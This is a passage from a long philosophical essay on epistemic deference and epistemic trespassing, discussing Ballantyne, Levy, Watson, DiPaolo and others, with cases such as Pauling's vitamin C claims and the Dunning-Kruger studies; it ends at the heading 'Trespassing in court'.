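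The argument is weakest where it treats reasons and sensitivity to evidence only as means to true belief. Lackey, for example, holds that someone who cannot notice counterevidence does not know what he is told, however good his informants are. Ahlstrom-Vij can fairly ask what that capacity is for, if not for avoiding error. But someone who thinks that believing rationally means responding to evidence will not accept that a community can respond on Larry's behalf.

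Larry has little skill beyond understanding what people say. On Kallestrup and Cavasin's account, his deferrals can succeed but are not apt, because he would have believed anyone. His community still needs someone to match questions to sources, and since Larry lacks that skill, his informants do it for him. If he asks a plumber about ibuprofen, the plumber must either know the answer or send him to someone who does.

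Larry would also stop being virtuous if he moved to the patient's town, where he would believe either her doctor or the neighbour who recommends ibuprofen for everything, whichever he had spoken to last. The patient knows which of them to ask, but in Audrey's town her ability to recognise credentials would not help her choose between ten practices with equally good certificates. This skill matters most in places between these extremes, where credentials are evidence of expertise and many people without them offer advice.

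### Improving people or their surroundings

If surroundings matter this much, improving them may be more useful than training the people who live in them. Levy defends this position, known as epistemic environmentalism, in his book *Bad Beliefs*. Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree that improving surroundings should take priority. They compare false beliefs to obesity, which we are unlikely to reduce by urging people to eat better while cheap, unhealthy food is everywhere.

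They object to Levy's argument, as they read it, that it is rational to defer, more or less without question, to whoever counts as an authority in one's community. This would make a creationist who trusts his preacher as rational as a student who trusts her biology professor. As they read Levy, such deference is rational because it lets knowledge accumulate. He describes an experiment in which an adult used a rake inefficiently to pull in sweets. Children tended to copy the adult exactly, while chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better. But by copying one another, people inherit techniques that none of them could have invented alone.

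Simpson and Handfield reply that deferring can also cut people off from knowledge. Levy discusses nineteenth-century colonial explorers who dismissed Indigenous people's advice about food, which could have saved their lives. He concludes that they should have deferred more. Simpson and Handfield point out that the explorers, like creationists, deferred constantly, for example about navigation in the explorers' case, but refused to learn from outsiders.

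Simpson and Handfield's main counterexample is a cult whose leader predicts that the world will end on a certain date. The date passes, and the leader explains why the end will come in twelve months instead. A worried follower consults someone else who seems credible, who tells him he has joined a cult. The leader and this second person are both apparent authorities, so the advice to defer to authorities cannot settle whom he should believe. Simpson and Handfield think he should notice that the leader is inventing excuses.

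They also argue that Levy's view undermines his own programme. To build a better environment, some people must decide which sources deserve to be heard, and they cannot do this by deferring to whoever already has a reputation. A community therefore needs some people who question authorities as well as many who rely on them. Designers of learning algorithms face a similar trade-off between exploiting what a system has already learned and exploring for something better.

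Levy replies that they have misread him, though he admits that his presentation was confusing. In his view, deferring is rational because testimony is evidence, whether or not deferring helps the group. People with false beliefs have often reasoned well from misleading evidence about whom to trust, as patients did for most of history when they relied on doctors whose treatments did not work. He also denies that people defer uncritically. As they grow up, they learn without special training to consider whether a speaker is competent, has a motive to mislead, and is saying something plausible. Levy cites research in which the order of names on a ballot paper significantly affected only voters who had no other basis for choosing.

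This answers the charge that Levy recommends blind trust, but the two sides still disagree about the cult. Levy rejects any general rule of discounting experts who seem to be making excuses, because climate sceptics use it too, for instance when they say that scientists switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because of cold winters. He thinks laypeople should be very slow to conclude that experts are wrong, and should never do so without help from other experts. This is sensible advice about climate science, where it takes some expertise to know whether a cold winter counts against a warming trend. But the cult follower can count the failed prediction against the leader without judging the excuse, because the leader named a date and the world did not end.

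Levy expects little from training people to think better, since he believes they already think well. Simpson and Handfield expect some benefit, though less than from improving the information people receive. Audrey's case supports Levy, because more practice in recognising certificates would not help her. But whoever inspects the practices in her town must be willing to question certificates, as Simpson and Handfield insist. Levy can accept this, since he encourages people to dissent within their own narrow field of expertise, and doctors could inspect other doctors. It is less clear who, on his view, could choose sources for a newspaper or a search engine, which has to cover every field.

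### Imitating the marks of expertise online

A person may come closer to Audrey's predicament when searching for health advice online than she would in any real town. Croce and Marsili (2025), in *Misplaced trust in expertise*, argue that many people hold debunked beliefs because they trust the wrong experts, not because they have stopped trusting experts. In surveys, the share of American adults who were confident that scientists act in the public interest was 76% in early 2016 and 77% in 2021, although a 2023 survey found a decline.

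On their definition, trust is misplaced when someone believes a claim because she takes the speaker to be an expert, and so a reliable source on the question, but the speaker is not reliable. A reliable source has adequate reasons by the standards of the field and does not sound more certain than those reasons allow. Trust can therefore be well placed even when the source makes an honest mistake. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on the surface of Mars. The lines were an illusion, but his report was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell then announced that intelligent aliens had dug the lines as irrigation ditches, a claim other astronomers recognised as unfounded. People who believed Lowell misplaced their trust, but those who believed Schiaparelli did not. On Kallestrup and Cavasin's account both groups failed, because both ended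 up with false beliefs.

Some unreliable sources are fake experts, who lack the competence they claim. Croce and Marsili's main example is Del Bigtree, a film and television producer with no medical training who campaigns against vaccines. He speaks well, draws large crowds, and is president of an organisation he founded. To a newcomer, these can look like knowledge, reputation and a professional position. Other fake experts rely on credentials from a different subject, such as a retired history professor who studies supposed alien abductions and calls himself a scientist.

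Rogue experts have no need to imitate anything. They are competent in their field but persistently make claims in it that the evidence does not support. Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, later made wild claims about homoeopathy and COVID-19 vaccines. A layperson who looked up his credentials would have found that they were genuine. Rogue experts may cite studies without mentioning that journals have retracted them, or leave out the evidence on the other side. Croce and Marsili consider them more dangerous than fake experts, because the usual checks count in their favour. (A third group consists of experts who pronounce on matters outside their own field.)

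These sources often leave clues, such as a record of misconduct or published corrections of their claims, whereas Audrey had none. But a layperson may never come across these clues, or may decide that powerful interests are punishing the expert for speaking out. Croce and Marsili conclude that the harder it was to see that a source was unreliable, the less a person is to blame for trusting it. Their examples show how people can come to trust the wrong experts, but not how often this happens.

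### When conditions stop being normal

Kallestrup and Cavasin require only that "most" recognised experts be authorities. Taken literally, this requirement is too weak. Suppose an authority answers a yes/no question correctly, through competence, 90% of the time, while an impostor guesses and is right half the time. The table shows the results for a layperson who picks a recognised expert at random. Her deferral succeeds only if she gets a true answer from an authority.

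| Share of recognised experts who are authorities | Chance of a successful deferral | Chance of a true belief |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | about 86% | 88% |
| 75% | about 68% | 80% |
| 51% | about 46% | about 70% |
| 10% | 9% | 54% |

When authorities are only a bare majority, fewer than half of all deferrals succeed. Sosa says that a person with a complete competence would very likely succeed if she tried, so normal conditions must require much more than a majority. There is no obvious point at which conditions stop being normal, and a decision about surgery may require a higher standard than one about cough medicine. *Watching People Watching People* also treats this as a matter of degree. On its account, our ways of spotting authorities depend on certain background conditions, and mistakes become more likely if any of these conditions fails.

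The share of authorities among all recognised experts can also be the wrong figure, because what matters is which experts a layperson is likely to reach by the route she uses. Suppose 1,000 people with medical degrees post about vaccines, and only ten are rogue experts. If those ten attract two-thirds of the views, someone who believes whichever doctor appears on her screen will be listening to a rogue expert two times out of three. Conditions can therefore be normal for a patient who asks about vaccines at her local surgery but abnormal for a neighbour who looks on her phone.

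Watson suggests that laypeople form relationships with experts in neighbouring fields. This can sometimes help, because those experts can often tell whether someone knows the subject. A pharmacist who filled prescriptions from all ten practices in Audrey's town would soon notice which doctors did not understand what they were prescribing. If Audrey knew the pharmacist well enough to ask, she could choose a practice without relying on the certificates.

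## What epistemic trespassing is

Unlike the impostors in Audrey's town, Linus Pauling was a real expert, a chemist who won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested high doses and found that they did neither. The medical establishment dismissed him as a crackpot, and he accused it of fraud and careless science. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign promoting the vitamin and made fortunes from their sales.

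In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) defines epistemic trespassers as people who are competent to make good judgements in one field but move to another where they are not, and pass judgement there. His first example is Pauling. The complaint is at least as old as Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates finds that successful Athenian craftsmen think themselves wise about other important matters too.

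Ballantyne does not object to experts who look into questions outside their field. Pauling could have suggested that vitamin C might help cancer patients and left medical researchers to find out. He trespassed by being confident of the answer. Trespassers can harm the people who believe them, but Ballantyne is mainly concerned with whether the trespassers' own beliefs are reasonable. He also leaves out laypeople, though in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* he and the psychologist David Dunning use the term more broadly, for any non-expert who rejects the experts' judgement in favour of his own.

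### Lacking evidence, skills or both

Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than an academic discipline. Experts in a field have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and the skill to evaluate that evidence well. An expert can answer responsibly and still be wrong. Many of Isaac Newton's views were mistaken, but he was an expert on the physics of his day because he had enough of the available evidence and judged it well.

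Ballantyne's account of expertise resembles Kallestrup and Cavasin's definition of an epistemic authority, but Ballantyne measures the expert against the standard of a field, not against the person deferring. Pauling surely knew more about vitamin C than most people who bought the tablets. He may even have been an authority for them on its chemistry, but he did not meet the standard for judging whether it cures disease.

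An expert can fall short in another field by lacking its evidence, its skills, or both. Ballantyne's descriptions of his examples suggest how to sort them into these three types, though he does not do so himself.

The philosopher Colin McGinn wrote a book about disgust, and reviewers complained that he had ignored the existing research on it. If they were right, he lacked evidence. Pauling's case looks different, at least once the studies had come out. He knew what the researchers had concluded and called their work careless, so his mistake probably lay in how he evaluated the evidence. (Pride may have had as much to do with it as any lack of skill.)

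The biologist Richard Dawkins has written and lectured on religion. According to Ballantyne, experts in the philosophy of religion say that he misses the real issues and attacks arguments nobody makes. In *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty*, a blogger takes this as a lack of skill in argument. But Dawkins may also lack evidence, since someone who attacks the wrong arguments may never have read the right ones. This matters because a trespasser who lacks only evidence can catch up by reading, while one who lacks skills may read everything and still misjudge it.

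### Questions that belong to several fields

Pauling trespassed when he went outside chemistry to make claims about cancer. Many researchers trespass while working on their usual question, because it turns out to need evidence or skills from another field as well. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized".

The blogger's example is how best to move America's electricity grids to renewable energy. An infrastructure engineer knows how much power the lines can carry and how to keep supply and demand in balance. She may not know how often the wind drops across a whole region for a week, which is a question for climatologists. She can estimate how much storage the grid needs far better than a layperson can, so she may not notice that much of her estimate depends on a guess about the weather.

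A question can also become hybrid over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will by analysing concepts and inventing counterexamples. Then neuroscientists reported unconscious precursors of what seem to be free choices, and experimental philosophers began running studies on what influences people's judgements about the thought experiments. Philosophers who kept answering "Are we free?" exactly as before were now trespassing.

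Ballantyne concludes that trespassing is common in interdisciplinary work, because people who take up hybrid questions often lack expertise in at least one of the fields involved. He also suspects that universities and funding bodies encourage it by paying for interdisciplinary research. He gives no figures for how often it happens.

Researchers who discover that they are trespassing can learn the other field. The philosopher Alfred Mele did this when scientists announced that free will was an illusion, but Ballantyne thinks few people on either side have done the same. They can also narrow their question. A philosopher might address only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, instead of whether people are free. Ballantyne warns that even this question now draws on experiments about people's intuitions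 and on the philosophy of science. Making a conditional claim is safer. The engineer can say that if the wind never drops for more than five days, a certain amount of storage will be enough.

### Three defences

An expert who answers a question without the other field's resources has not necessarily done anything wrong. Ballantyne compares her to a mechanic who knows two tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. If the quick test is reliable, he can trust its result without running the slow one. But the comparison fails for someone who knows her question is hybrid, because she has reason to doubt that her own field's methods are enough. She needs some special reason to think her answer is still reasonable, and Ballantyne considers three.

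**The other field has nothing relevant to offer.** Astrologers have techniques that Ballantyne lacks, but he rejects their claims because he thinks those techniques are unreliable. An expert might also know that the other field's evidence could only strengthen her conclusion. The blogger imagines a currency expert who doubts that Bitcoin will come into general use because its transactions are slow. He doesn't need to study Bitcoin's energy consumption, since high consumption could only make its prospects worse.

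Ballantyne replies that few cases are so simple. The evidence on a hybrid question usually points in several directions, and it is easy to dismiss a field one doesn't know. Many philosophers outside his own specialism, the theory of knowledge, have told him that the Gettier problem is a complete waste of time. To find out whether a field is worthless, an expert must ask people who know it or study it herself, and if she studies it enough she is no longer trespassing. McGinn gave this kind of defence when he told his reviewers that his question about disgust belonged to philosophy alone, so he could ignore the experiments. Without reading them, it is hard to tell whether that is true.

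Ballantyne argues that an expert who believes her own evidence settles a question should be able to explain why other people are still arguing about it.

Sometimes there is a good explanation for why a debate continues. Pauling kept promoting vitamin C after the studies had gone against him, with help from companies that profited from the promotion, and his persistence gave medical researchers no reason to become less confident. But Pauling had his own explanation, which was that the establishment was dishonest. An explanation for why a debate continues is therefore worth little without independent evidence.

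Ballantyne expects that one of the most common defences of trespassing will be that the expert's skills transfer to the other field. Dawkins, for example, has said that he does not see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. But someone whose skills transfer perfectly still lacks the other field's evidence. Ballantyne also doubts that skills transfer as easily as experts suppose, and cites a century of psychological research on the question.

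### How well skills transfer

In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, schoolboys shot at an underwater target. Half of them first heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes a submerged object appear to be somewhere else. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. They had transferred what they knew, but only to a very similar task a short time later.

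Transfer often fails when the setting changes more. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. People also sometimes apply skills where they do not belong. When researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, about three-quarters gave a number. One boy, who had added the two numbers to get 36, explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems.

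Samuel Wineburg's study is the most useful for judging trespassers because some of its participants were experts. He gave historians and high school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution, and asked them to work out what had happened. The historians considered who had written each document and why, while the students relied on their own experience. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other periods and places did better than the students. Skill in reading sources thus transferred from one part of history to another, though with some loss.

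Ballantyne draws two lessons from this research. First, a trespasser has no track record in the new field to show that her skills work there. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz says he can play bebop, we should ask to hear him. Second, general advice such as "consider both sides" is of little use to someone who knows too little to say what the other side would be.

The blogger thinks this is the least justified part of Ballantyne's case. Many of the studies are decades old and come from psychology, where many results have failed to replicate. The pianist might have a record of picking up new styles by ear, which would be some evidence about jazz. A good grasp of statistics and experimental design may be most of what a person needs to read research in medicine or the social sciences. These are fair points, and Wineburg's study of historians partly supports them. Some experts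 can use this defence, especially in neighbouring fields that rely on the same methods, but it doesn't help Dawkins much, because the methods of evolutionary biology and the philosophy of religion have little in common.

### Overconfidence

These defences rarely work, yet trespassers are very sure of themselves. Ballantyne attributes their confidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack the knowledge to answer a question well also lack the knowledge to see that they have answered it badly. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell students and asked them to estimate how they compared with other students on a scale from 0 to 99. In the first test, students judged how funny 30 jokes were, with professional comedians' ratings as the standard. The table shows the lowest-scoring quarter's results on this test and two others, which had 20 questions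 each.

| Test | Students tested | Actual percentile of the lowest quarter | Where they placed their own ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising good jokes | 65 | 12th | 58th |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12th | 68th |
| English grammar | 84 | 10th | 67th |

These figures make the effect look larger than it is. Someone at the bottom can hardly guess too low, and people of all abilities tend to rate themselves somewhat above average. On the logic test, the lowest quarter guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile, and the highest quarter guessed the 68th. If everyone guessed about the 65th, the worst performers would be furthest off even if they were no worse than others at judging themselves. A critic in Scientific American objects that the comparison with other students grossly exaggerates the overestimate. The number of questions students thought they had got right is a better measure.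 The lowest quarter thought they had got 14.2 of the 20 logic questions right, when they had got 9.6. The highest quarter thought they had got 14.0, when they had got 16.9.

Other parts of the research are harder to explain as a statistical artefact. Some weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning asked the highest and lowest quarters to mark five other students' papers. The best students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the weakest. After seeing the papers, the best students raised their estimates of their own rank, which had been too low, but the weakest did not lower theirs. In a fourth study, half of the 140 students received about ten minutes' training in logic after taking a test. The training helped weak students recognise how badly they had done. In a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026),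 Dunning answered critics who call the whole effect statistical noise. He said that there are established ways to correct for this problem, and that other researchers have examined the effect with them in mind.

Other studies suggest that a little learning can increase overconfidence. Carmen Sanchez and Dunning, in *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), had people diagnose invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were helpful but not decisive. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right, as Ballantyne and Dunning (2022) explain in *Skeptics say, 'Do your own research.' It's not that simple*. They began cautiously, but after a handful of correct diagnoses their confidence rose far above their accuracy. Later mistakes brought it closer to their real ability. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, explain that beginners quickly form a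 theory from very few cases, some of which they got right by luck. Pauling's own experience was unlikely to correct him in this way, because most people recover from a cold whatever they take.

People who consider themselves knowledgeable also claim to know things that do not exist. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance in general and about 15 financial terms. The researchers had made up three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" (Association for Psychological Science, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). The more expert people thought they were, the more readily they claimed to recognise the invented terms. In the 2026 publication, Dunning describes a similar test at the end of a university course on psychology and law, where 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of invented concepts,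 far more than in a comparison class. However, Atir and her colleagues propose in the journal OBHDP (2024) that people who actually know more about a topic overclaim less.

None of these experiments tested established experts outside their own field. Most participants were students or beginners, and a Nobel laureate might be more or less cautious than they were. The experiment with the psychology and law course comes closest, because it suggests that learning a subject can make people feel familiar with ideas they have never encountered. The research makes it plausible that trespassers often cannot tell that they are trespassing, but it does not show how often this happens.

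### The argument for modesty

Ballantyne thinks that once researchers understand trespassing, they should be far less confident about many important questions. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many important questions are hybrid.
2. Most researchers who answer a hybrid question lack enough evidence or skill in at least one of the relevant fields.
3. To answer it reliably or responsibly, a person needs enough evidence and skill in all of them.
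4. So a researcher who realises that she falls short has reason to be less confident, unless she has reason to accept one of the three defences.
5. Researchers seldom have reason to accept any of them.
6. So researchers who realise that they are trespassing should usually become less confident, unless they learn the other field or retreat to a narrower question.

The blogger attacks the fifth step by arguing that skills transfer more often than Ballantyne allows. The argument would then apply to fewer people, but still to many. The third step is weaker because it leaves out deference. Ballantyne says that novices can sometimes answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly by trusting its experts. If so, the engineer can work out the storage from her own knowledge of grids and take the wind figures from people who study wind, without becoming a climatologist.

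Suppose, using invented numbers, that her plan will work only if she is right about both the grid and the wind. She has a 95% chance of being right about the grid and a 60% chance of guessing correctly about the wind. If the two are independent, her plan has a 57% chance of working, although she may feel 95% sure because she is thinking about the part she knows. If she asks a climatologist who is right about the wind 90% of the time, the chance rises to about 86%.

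Ballantyne allows something similar at the end of his paper. He suspects that we have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests that we never do it alone. If a colleague from the other field tests an answer and thinks it sounds right, the answer becomes more reasonable. He calls this an "easement", after the legal right to cross someone else's land. But this gives a researcher another option besides learning the other field or giving up her confident answer, so the third step is false as it stands.

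A weaker version of the argument still holds. A researcher who lacks expertise in a relevant field, and has not relied on anyone who has it, should be less confident. Relying on someone well is also hard because, as Ballantyne admits, the engineer has to know whether her colleague's views are representative of climatology and what to do if other climatologists disagree. She faces Goldman's problem again, although she can probably follow more of the climatologists' arguments than a layperson could. Levy and Varley accordingly hold in *Mind the guardrails* that even a trespasser with relevant skills and evidence must know how and to whom to defer.

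### Neighbours rather than trespassers

Watson thinks Ballantyne is wrong to treat crossing into another field as suspicious. In Watson's reading, Ballantyne imagines fields as ranches in a Western, where the owner meets every stranger with a gun. Watson instead compares fields to farms whose owners know one another, help each other, and come and go without special permission.

In Watson's main example, a haematologist (a specialist in blood) is in charge of a hospital patient's care, and an oncologist advises her to arrange a bone marrow transplant. She rejects the advice because the patient cannot absorb enough nourishment to qualify for one. She is not an expert on cancer, but she knows enough about medicine and about this patient to see that the plan would fail. Watson argues that her decision is responsible even though it overrules a specialist on a matter that affects the patient's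 cancer treatment.

Watson explains such cases by the overlap between fields. An estate agent learns a lot about mortgages, so a lender should listen if she says the documents contain a mistake. A hospital lawyer can speak with authority about the official criteria for brain death, because lawyers help to write the hospital's policies on it, but she would be trespassing if she recommended a ventilator setting. Watson also allows that outsiders from distant fields sometimes have good ideas. When a drug company invited anyone online to try 21 problems that its chemists had failed to solve, outsiders solved just over a third. He thinks Ballantyne's easements suit cases like this, in which experts in the field check what the outsiders suggest.

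Much of this is compatible with Ballantyne's definition. As Watson says, the haematologist is not trespassing if she has enough evidence and skill to judge whether the patient could have a transplant. Ballantyne and Watson disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. Ballantyne expects the person who crosses a boundary to justify doing so, while Watson would presume in favour of anyone from a closely related field.

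Watson's presumption works well in a hospital, where colleagues see one another's results and can object at once. It is riskier in public, because trespassers are harder to spot when their field overlaps with the one they enter. Pauling understood the chemistry of vitamin C, but whether it cures colds depends on what happens to people who take it. Watson's own example of a clear trespasser is Andrew Wakefield, who linked the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella to autism in a fraudulent 1998 paper. Wakefield was a gastroenterologist, and Watson accepts that gastroenterology probably overlaps somewhat with immunology. A layperson who knows only that two fields overlap cannot tell whether a given claim falls in the part they share.

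### Who draws the borders

Both philosophers assume there is a fact about which field a question belongs to and who its experts are. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on the blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith asks who has the right to decide this. Dawkins had spent at least a decade writing about religion and no longer did biology, so one could call him a scholar of religion. Ballantyne counts philosophers of religion as the experts Dawkins should have listened to. But clergy might claim to know more about God, and sociologists more about what religion does to a society. Readers told Smith that many scholars in religious studies regard the philosophers of religion as the trespassers.

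Smith argues that, in practice, experts are people whom other experts accept, and that a group can keep its reputation for a long time without having the knowledge it claims. He calls this epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists, who in his view kept promising tests of their theory that never came, and a school of economists whose models bore little resemblance to the real economy. Critics from neighbouring fields had to take their case to the public before these groups lost their standing. If people had told the critics to keep to their own subjects, the errors might have lasted longer.

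Ballantyne has a partial answer. He defines expertise by evidence and skill, so squatters who award each other prizes are still not experts in his sense, and a critic who knows that their field is unsound can use the first of the three defences. This definition settles what trespassing is, but someone who wants to know whether she is trespassing still has to find out who has the evidence and skill, and usually she can only ask people with a reputation for having them.

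Smith also complains that Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. The mathematician John von Neumann made breakthroughs in economics, and the brewer W. S. Gosset contributed to statistics. In one study, researchers asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear that people would be willing to wear, and each group had more original ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own. *Friend or Foe?* goes further, claiming that trespassing is essential to scientific progress.

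Not all of these examples count against Ballantyne. The roofers offered ideas for others to test, which he encourages, and von Neumann may have learned enough economics to stop being an outsider. A list of successes also shows little without a count of the failures. Smith's best case is the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for public mask-wearing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, while health authorities were advising against it. She held a firm view outside her own field, and the authorities later adopted it.

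Tufekci and Pauling both contradicted the medical establishment, and evidence about health outcomes eventually helped to show who was right. The boundaries between fields matter less when such evidence is available, because anyone's claim can be tested against it. Comparable evidence is unlikely to settle whether Dawkins or his critics are right about God, so a reader who wants an expert's help must first decide whether to ask a philosopher, a priest or a sociologist.

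## What is wrong with trespassing

Pauling's public claim that vitamin C could treat cancer is open to two objections. He was in no position to be so sure, and he encouraged people to rely on a Nobel laureate about something unrelated to his prizes. If a chemist keeps a foolish opinion about cancer to himself, only the first objection applies, because he misleads nobody. The second can apply even when his opinion is sound, since announcing it may lead people to overestimate his expertise.

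Ballantyne's main argument is about the trespasser's belief, although he adds that real experts must spend time and money correcting trespassers. DiPaolo (2022) thinks that any argument about that belief leaves out an important part of what is wrong with trespassing.

### Evidence about one's own reliability

Ballantyne's argument relies on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person is placed to answer a question rather than about the answer. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and working out whether she has enough fuel. At high altitude, lack of oxygen can impair people's reasoning without their noticing. If Aisha learns that she is at risk of this, she has a reason to doubt her calculations, even though she has learned nothing new about her fuel.

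The engineer who guesses how long the wind can drop is in a similar position once she realises that the question belongs partly to climatology. She knows that she is at best a novice in that field and that novices' guesses are unreliable. If engineers who make such guesses are right 60% of the time, and she has no reason to think she does better, she should be about 60% sure, however confident she feels. Her guess may still be right, but Ballantyne would attribute that to luck.

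DiPaolo finds several limitations in this kind of analysis and uses them to argue for the first three of these requirements on an account of what is wrong with trespassing. He argues for the fourth separately.

- It should explain what is wrong in the cases that drew attention to trespassing in the first place.
- It should explain what is wrong even when trespassers do not acknowledge that they are trespassing.
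- Its explanation should depend on the fact that trespassers are experts.
- It should explain why some kinds of trespassing are worse than others.

The argument from higher-order evidence does not easily meet the second requirement, because it applies to people who recognise that they lack another field's evidence or skills. Pauling thought the medical establishment was dishonest, and Dawkins could not see what expertise philosophers of religion had that he lacked. Neither seems to have had the thought that was supposed to make him less confident, so the argument does not easily meet the first requirement either.

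Ballantyne could reply that their beliefs were unjustified anyway, since people can lack evidence without noticing. That seems right, but a plumber who guesses about cancer lacks the same evidence. This explanation fails the third requirement because Pauling's expertise in chemistry plays no part in it. The failure hardly matters if we are only asking whether a belief is reasonable, since the chemist's guess and the plumber's may be equally bad, but it does matter if we want to know why people had more reason to complain about Pauling than about the plumber.

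Telling trespassers where their field ends may not correct them either. DiPaolo (2021), in *I'm, like, a very smart person*, describes self-licensing, in which people use their own credentials to justify questionable conduct to themselves. One of his examples is Scott Atlas, a radiologist without expertise in epidemiology who became a leading adviser on the US coronavirus task force in 2020. On DiPaolo's account, Atlas insisted that the right policy was to let the virus spread until the population became immune. (Atlas denied advocating this.) A radiologist in that position might think that being a doctor makes him an expert on epidemics, or he might know that it doesn't but think that a doctor is entitled to pronounce on them anyway.

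Someone who reasons like this can hear that epidemiology is not his field and stay just as confident. DiPaolo compares relying on higher-order evidence in such cases to prescribing a drug that works only after the symptoms have gone. He accepts that outsiders can rarely tell which mistake a given person has made. The psychological research he draws on concerns moral conduct, such as giving to charity, so self-licensing is only a possible explanation of trespassing.

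### Abusing authority

DiPaolo proposes that trespassing is wrong because it abuses expert authority and neglects the vulnerability of novices. The signs a layperson relies on, such as a professorship or a prize, don't show her where an expert's ability ends, and the expert is much better placed to know. If he speaks outside his field without considering how she will take it, he exposes her to a risk she can hardly see. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* supports the idea that he owes her something, arguing that the public's dependence on experts gives trust in them a moral dimension.

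This proposal fits Pauling, who used his reputation as a double Nobel laureate to support his claims. It also covers trespassers who don't realise what they are doing, since people can be negligent without knowing it. For example, a driver who never checks his mirrors is negligent towards a cyclist he hasn't seen. The explanation depends on the trespasser's expertise, because someone without it has no expert authority to abuse.

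The proposal also suggests why some trespassing is worse. An expert can wrong his listeners more when he has more authority or when they are less able to check what he says. Scientists who work together are less vulnerable because they usually know one another's specialisms. Gerken's *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) argues that when such colleagues make claims about one another's fields, they can seriously hamper their joint work but can also improve it.

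A trespasser who turns out to be right is a test case for the proposal. Suppose a famous physicist announces on television, on a hunch, that a certain diet lowers blood pressure, and it does. He has still done wrong if viewers believed him because of his reputation in physics, just as a driver who jumps a red light does wrong even if the road is clear.

It is less obvious that trespassing is wrong when an outsider is right for good reasons. *Friend or Foe?* argues that some people labelled trespassers are trustworthy sources. An outsider who sets out her evidence so that readers can check it also relies less on her authority, which gives her less opportunity to abuse it.

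A trespasser who speaks only in private can still mislead someone. If Pauling had recommended vitamin C to a sick friend, the friend would have had as much reason to believe him as the public did, and as much difficulty checking. If he had written his opinion only in a locked diary, nobody would have relied on it. DiPaolo's proposal implies that he would then have done nothing wrong, although his belief would be no better founded. DiPaolo could say that the diarist is merely overconfident, like anyone else who guesses. But then his proposal explains only what is wrong with speaking, and Ballantyne's account is still needed to explain what is wrong with the belief.

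Laypeople raise a similar problem. Ballantyne and Dunning count them as trespassers too, and describe research in which a dismissive view of scientists was by far the most common among people who lacked basic knowledge of scientific method. Such people may be very confident, but they have no expert authority, and the patient's neighbour has none when he recommends ibuprofen. He is careless with her health and his belief is badly founded, but he does not commit the wrong that DiPaolo describes. DiPaolo defines trespassers as experts, so this is not much of an objection, but lay trespassing does need a different explanation, and the neighbour's lack of evidence provides one.

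An expert can also trespass without claiming any authority in the new field, and *Pseudoexpertise* uses this to distinguish trespassers from pseudoexperts. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson does not claim to be an expert on philosophy when he talks about it. But he has said that studying it at university "can really mess you up", and a student might well change her plans because a famous scientist said so. If he could have foreseen this and gave it no thought, he neglected her vulnerability, even though he never misrepresented his expertise.

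### Saying "I am not an expert on this"

Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, examines a guideline from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken for experts who make claims about somebody else's field. Under this guideline, they should make clear that they are not speaking as experts when listeners would probably, or reasonably, take their claims for expert testimony. Gerken's reason is that it is morally problematic to put people in circumstances that make it hard to form true beliefs, if one could easily have avoided it.

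In one of his examples, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming. She specialises in the composition of the atmosphere but answers a question about marine life. According to the guideline, she should say that marine life is outside her expertise.

By qualifying her answer, the meteorologist tells viewers to give it less weight. Suppose a viewer starts with even odds that the claim is true. An expert's word would multiply those odds by 4, making the claim 80% likely, while a well-informed outsider's would multiply them by only 1.5, making it 60% likely. A viewer who misses the qualification will therefore take the claim to be 80% likely when she should take it to be 60% likely. The meteorologist's own belief is no better supported, since qualifying her answer teaches her nothing about fish. She would help viewers more if she also told them to ask a marine biologist.

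The guideline also helps only speakers who notice that they have left their field. A radiologist who thinks every doctor is an expert on epidemics will see no need to qualify his claims, so he will break the guideline without realizing it.

Satta points out that the guideline is ambiguous. It could mean that qualifying a claim makes it permissible, as the owner's permission makes it permissible to cross his land. Or it could mean only that the qualification makes a wrong less serious, as calling the emergency services makes a hit-and-run less serious. The first reading seems right for the meteorologist, as long as viewers understand her and she doesn't sound more certain than she should be.

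### Trespassing in court

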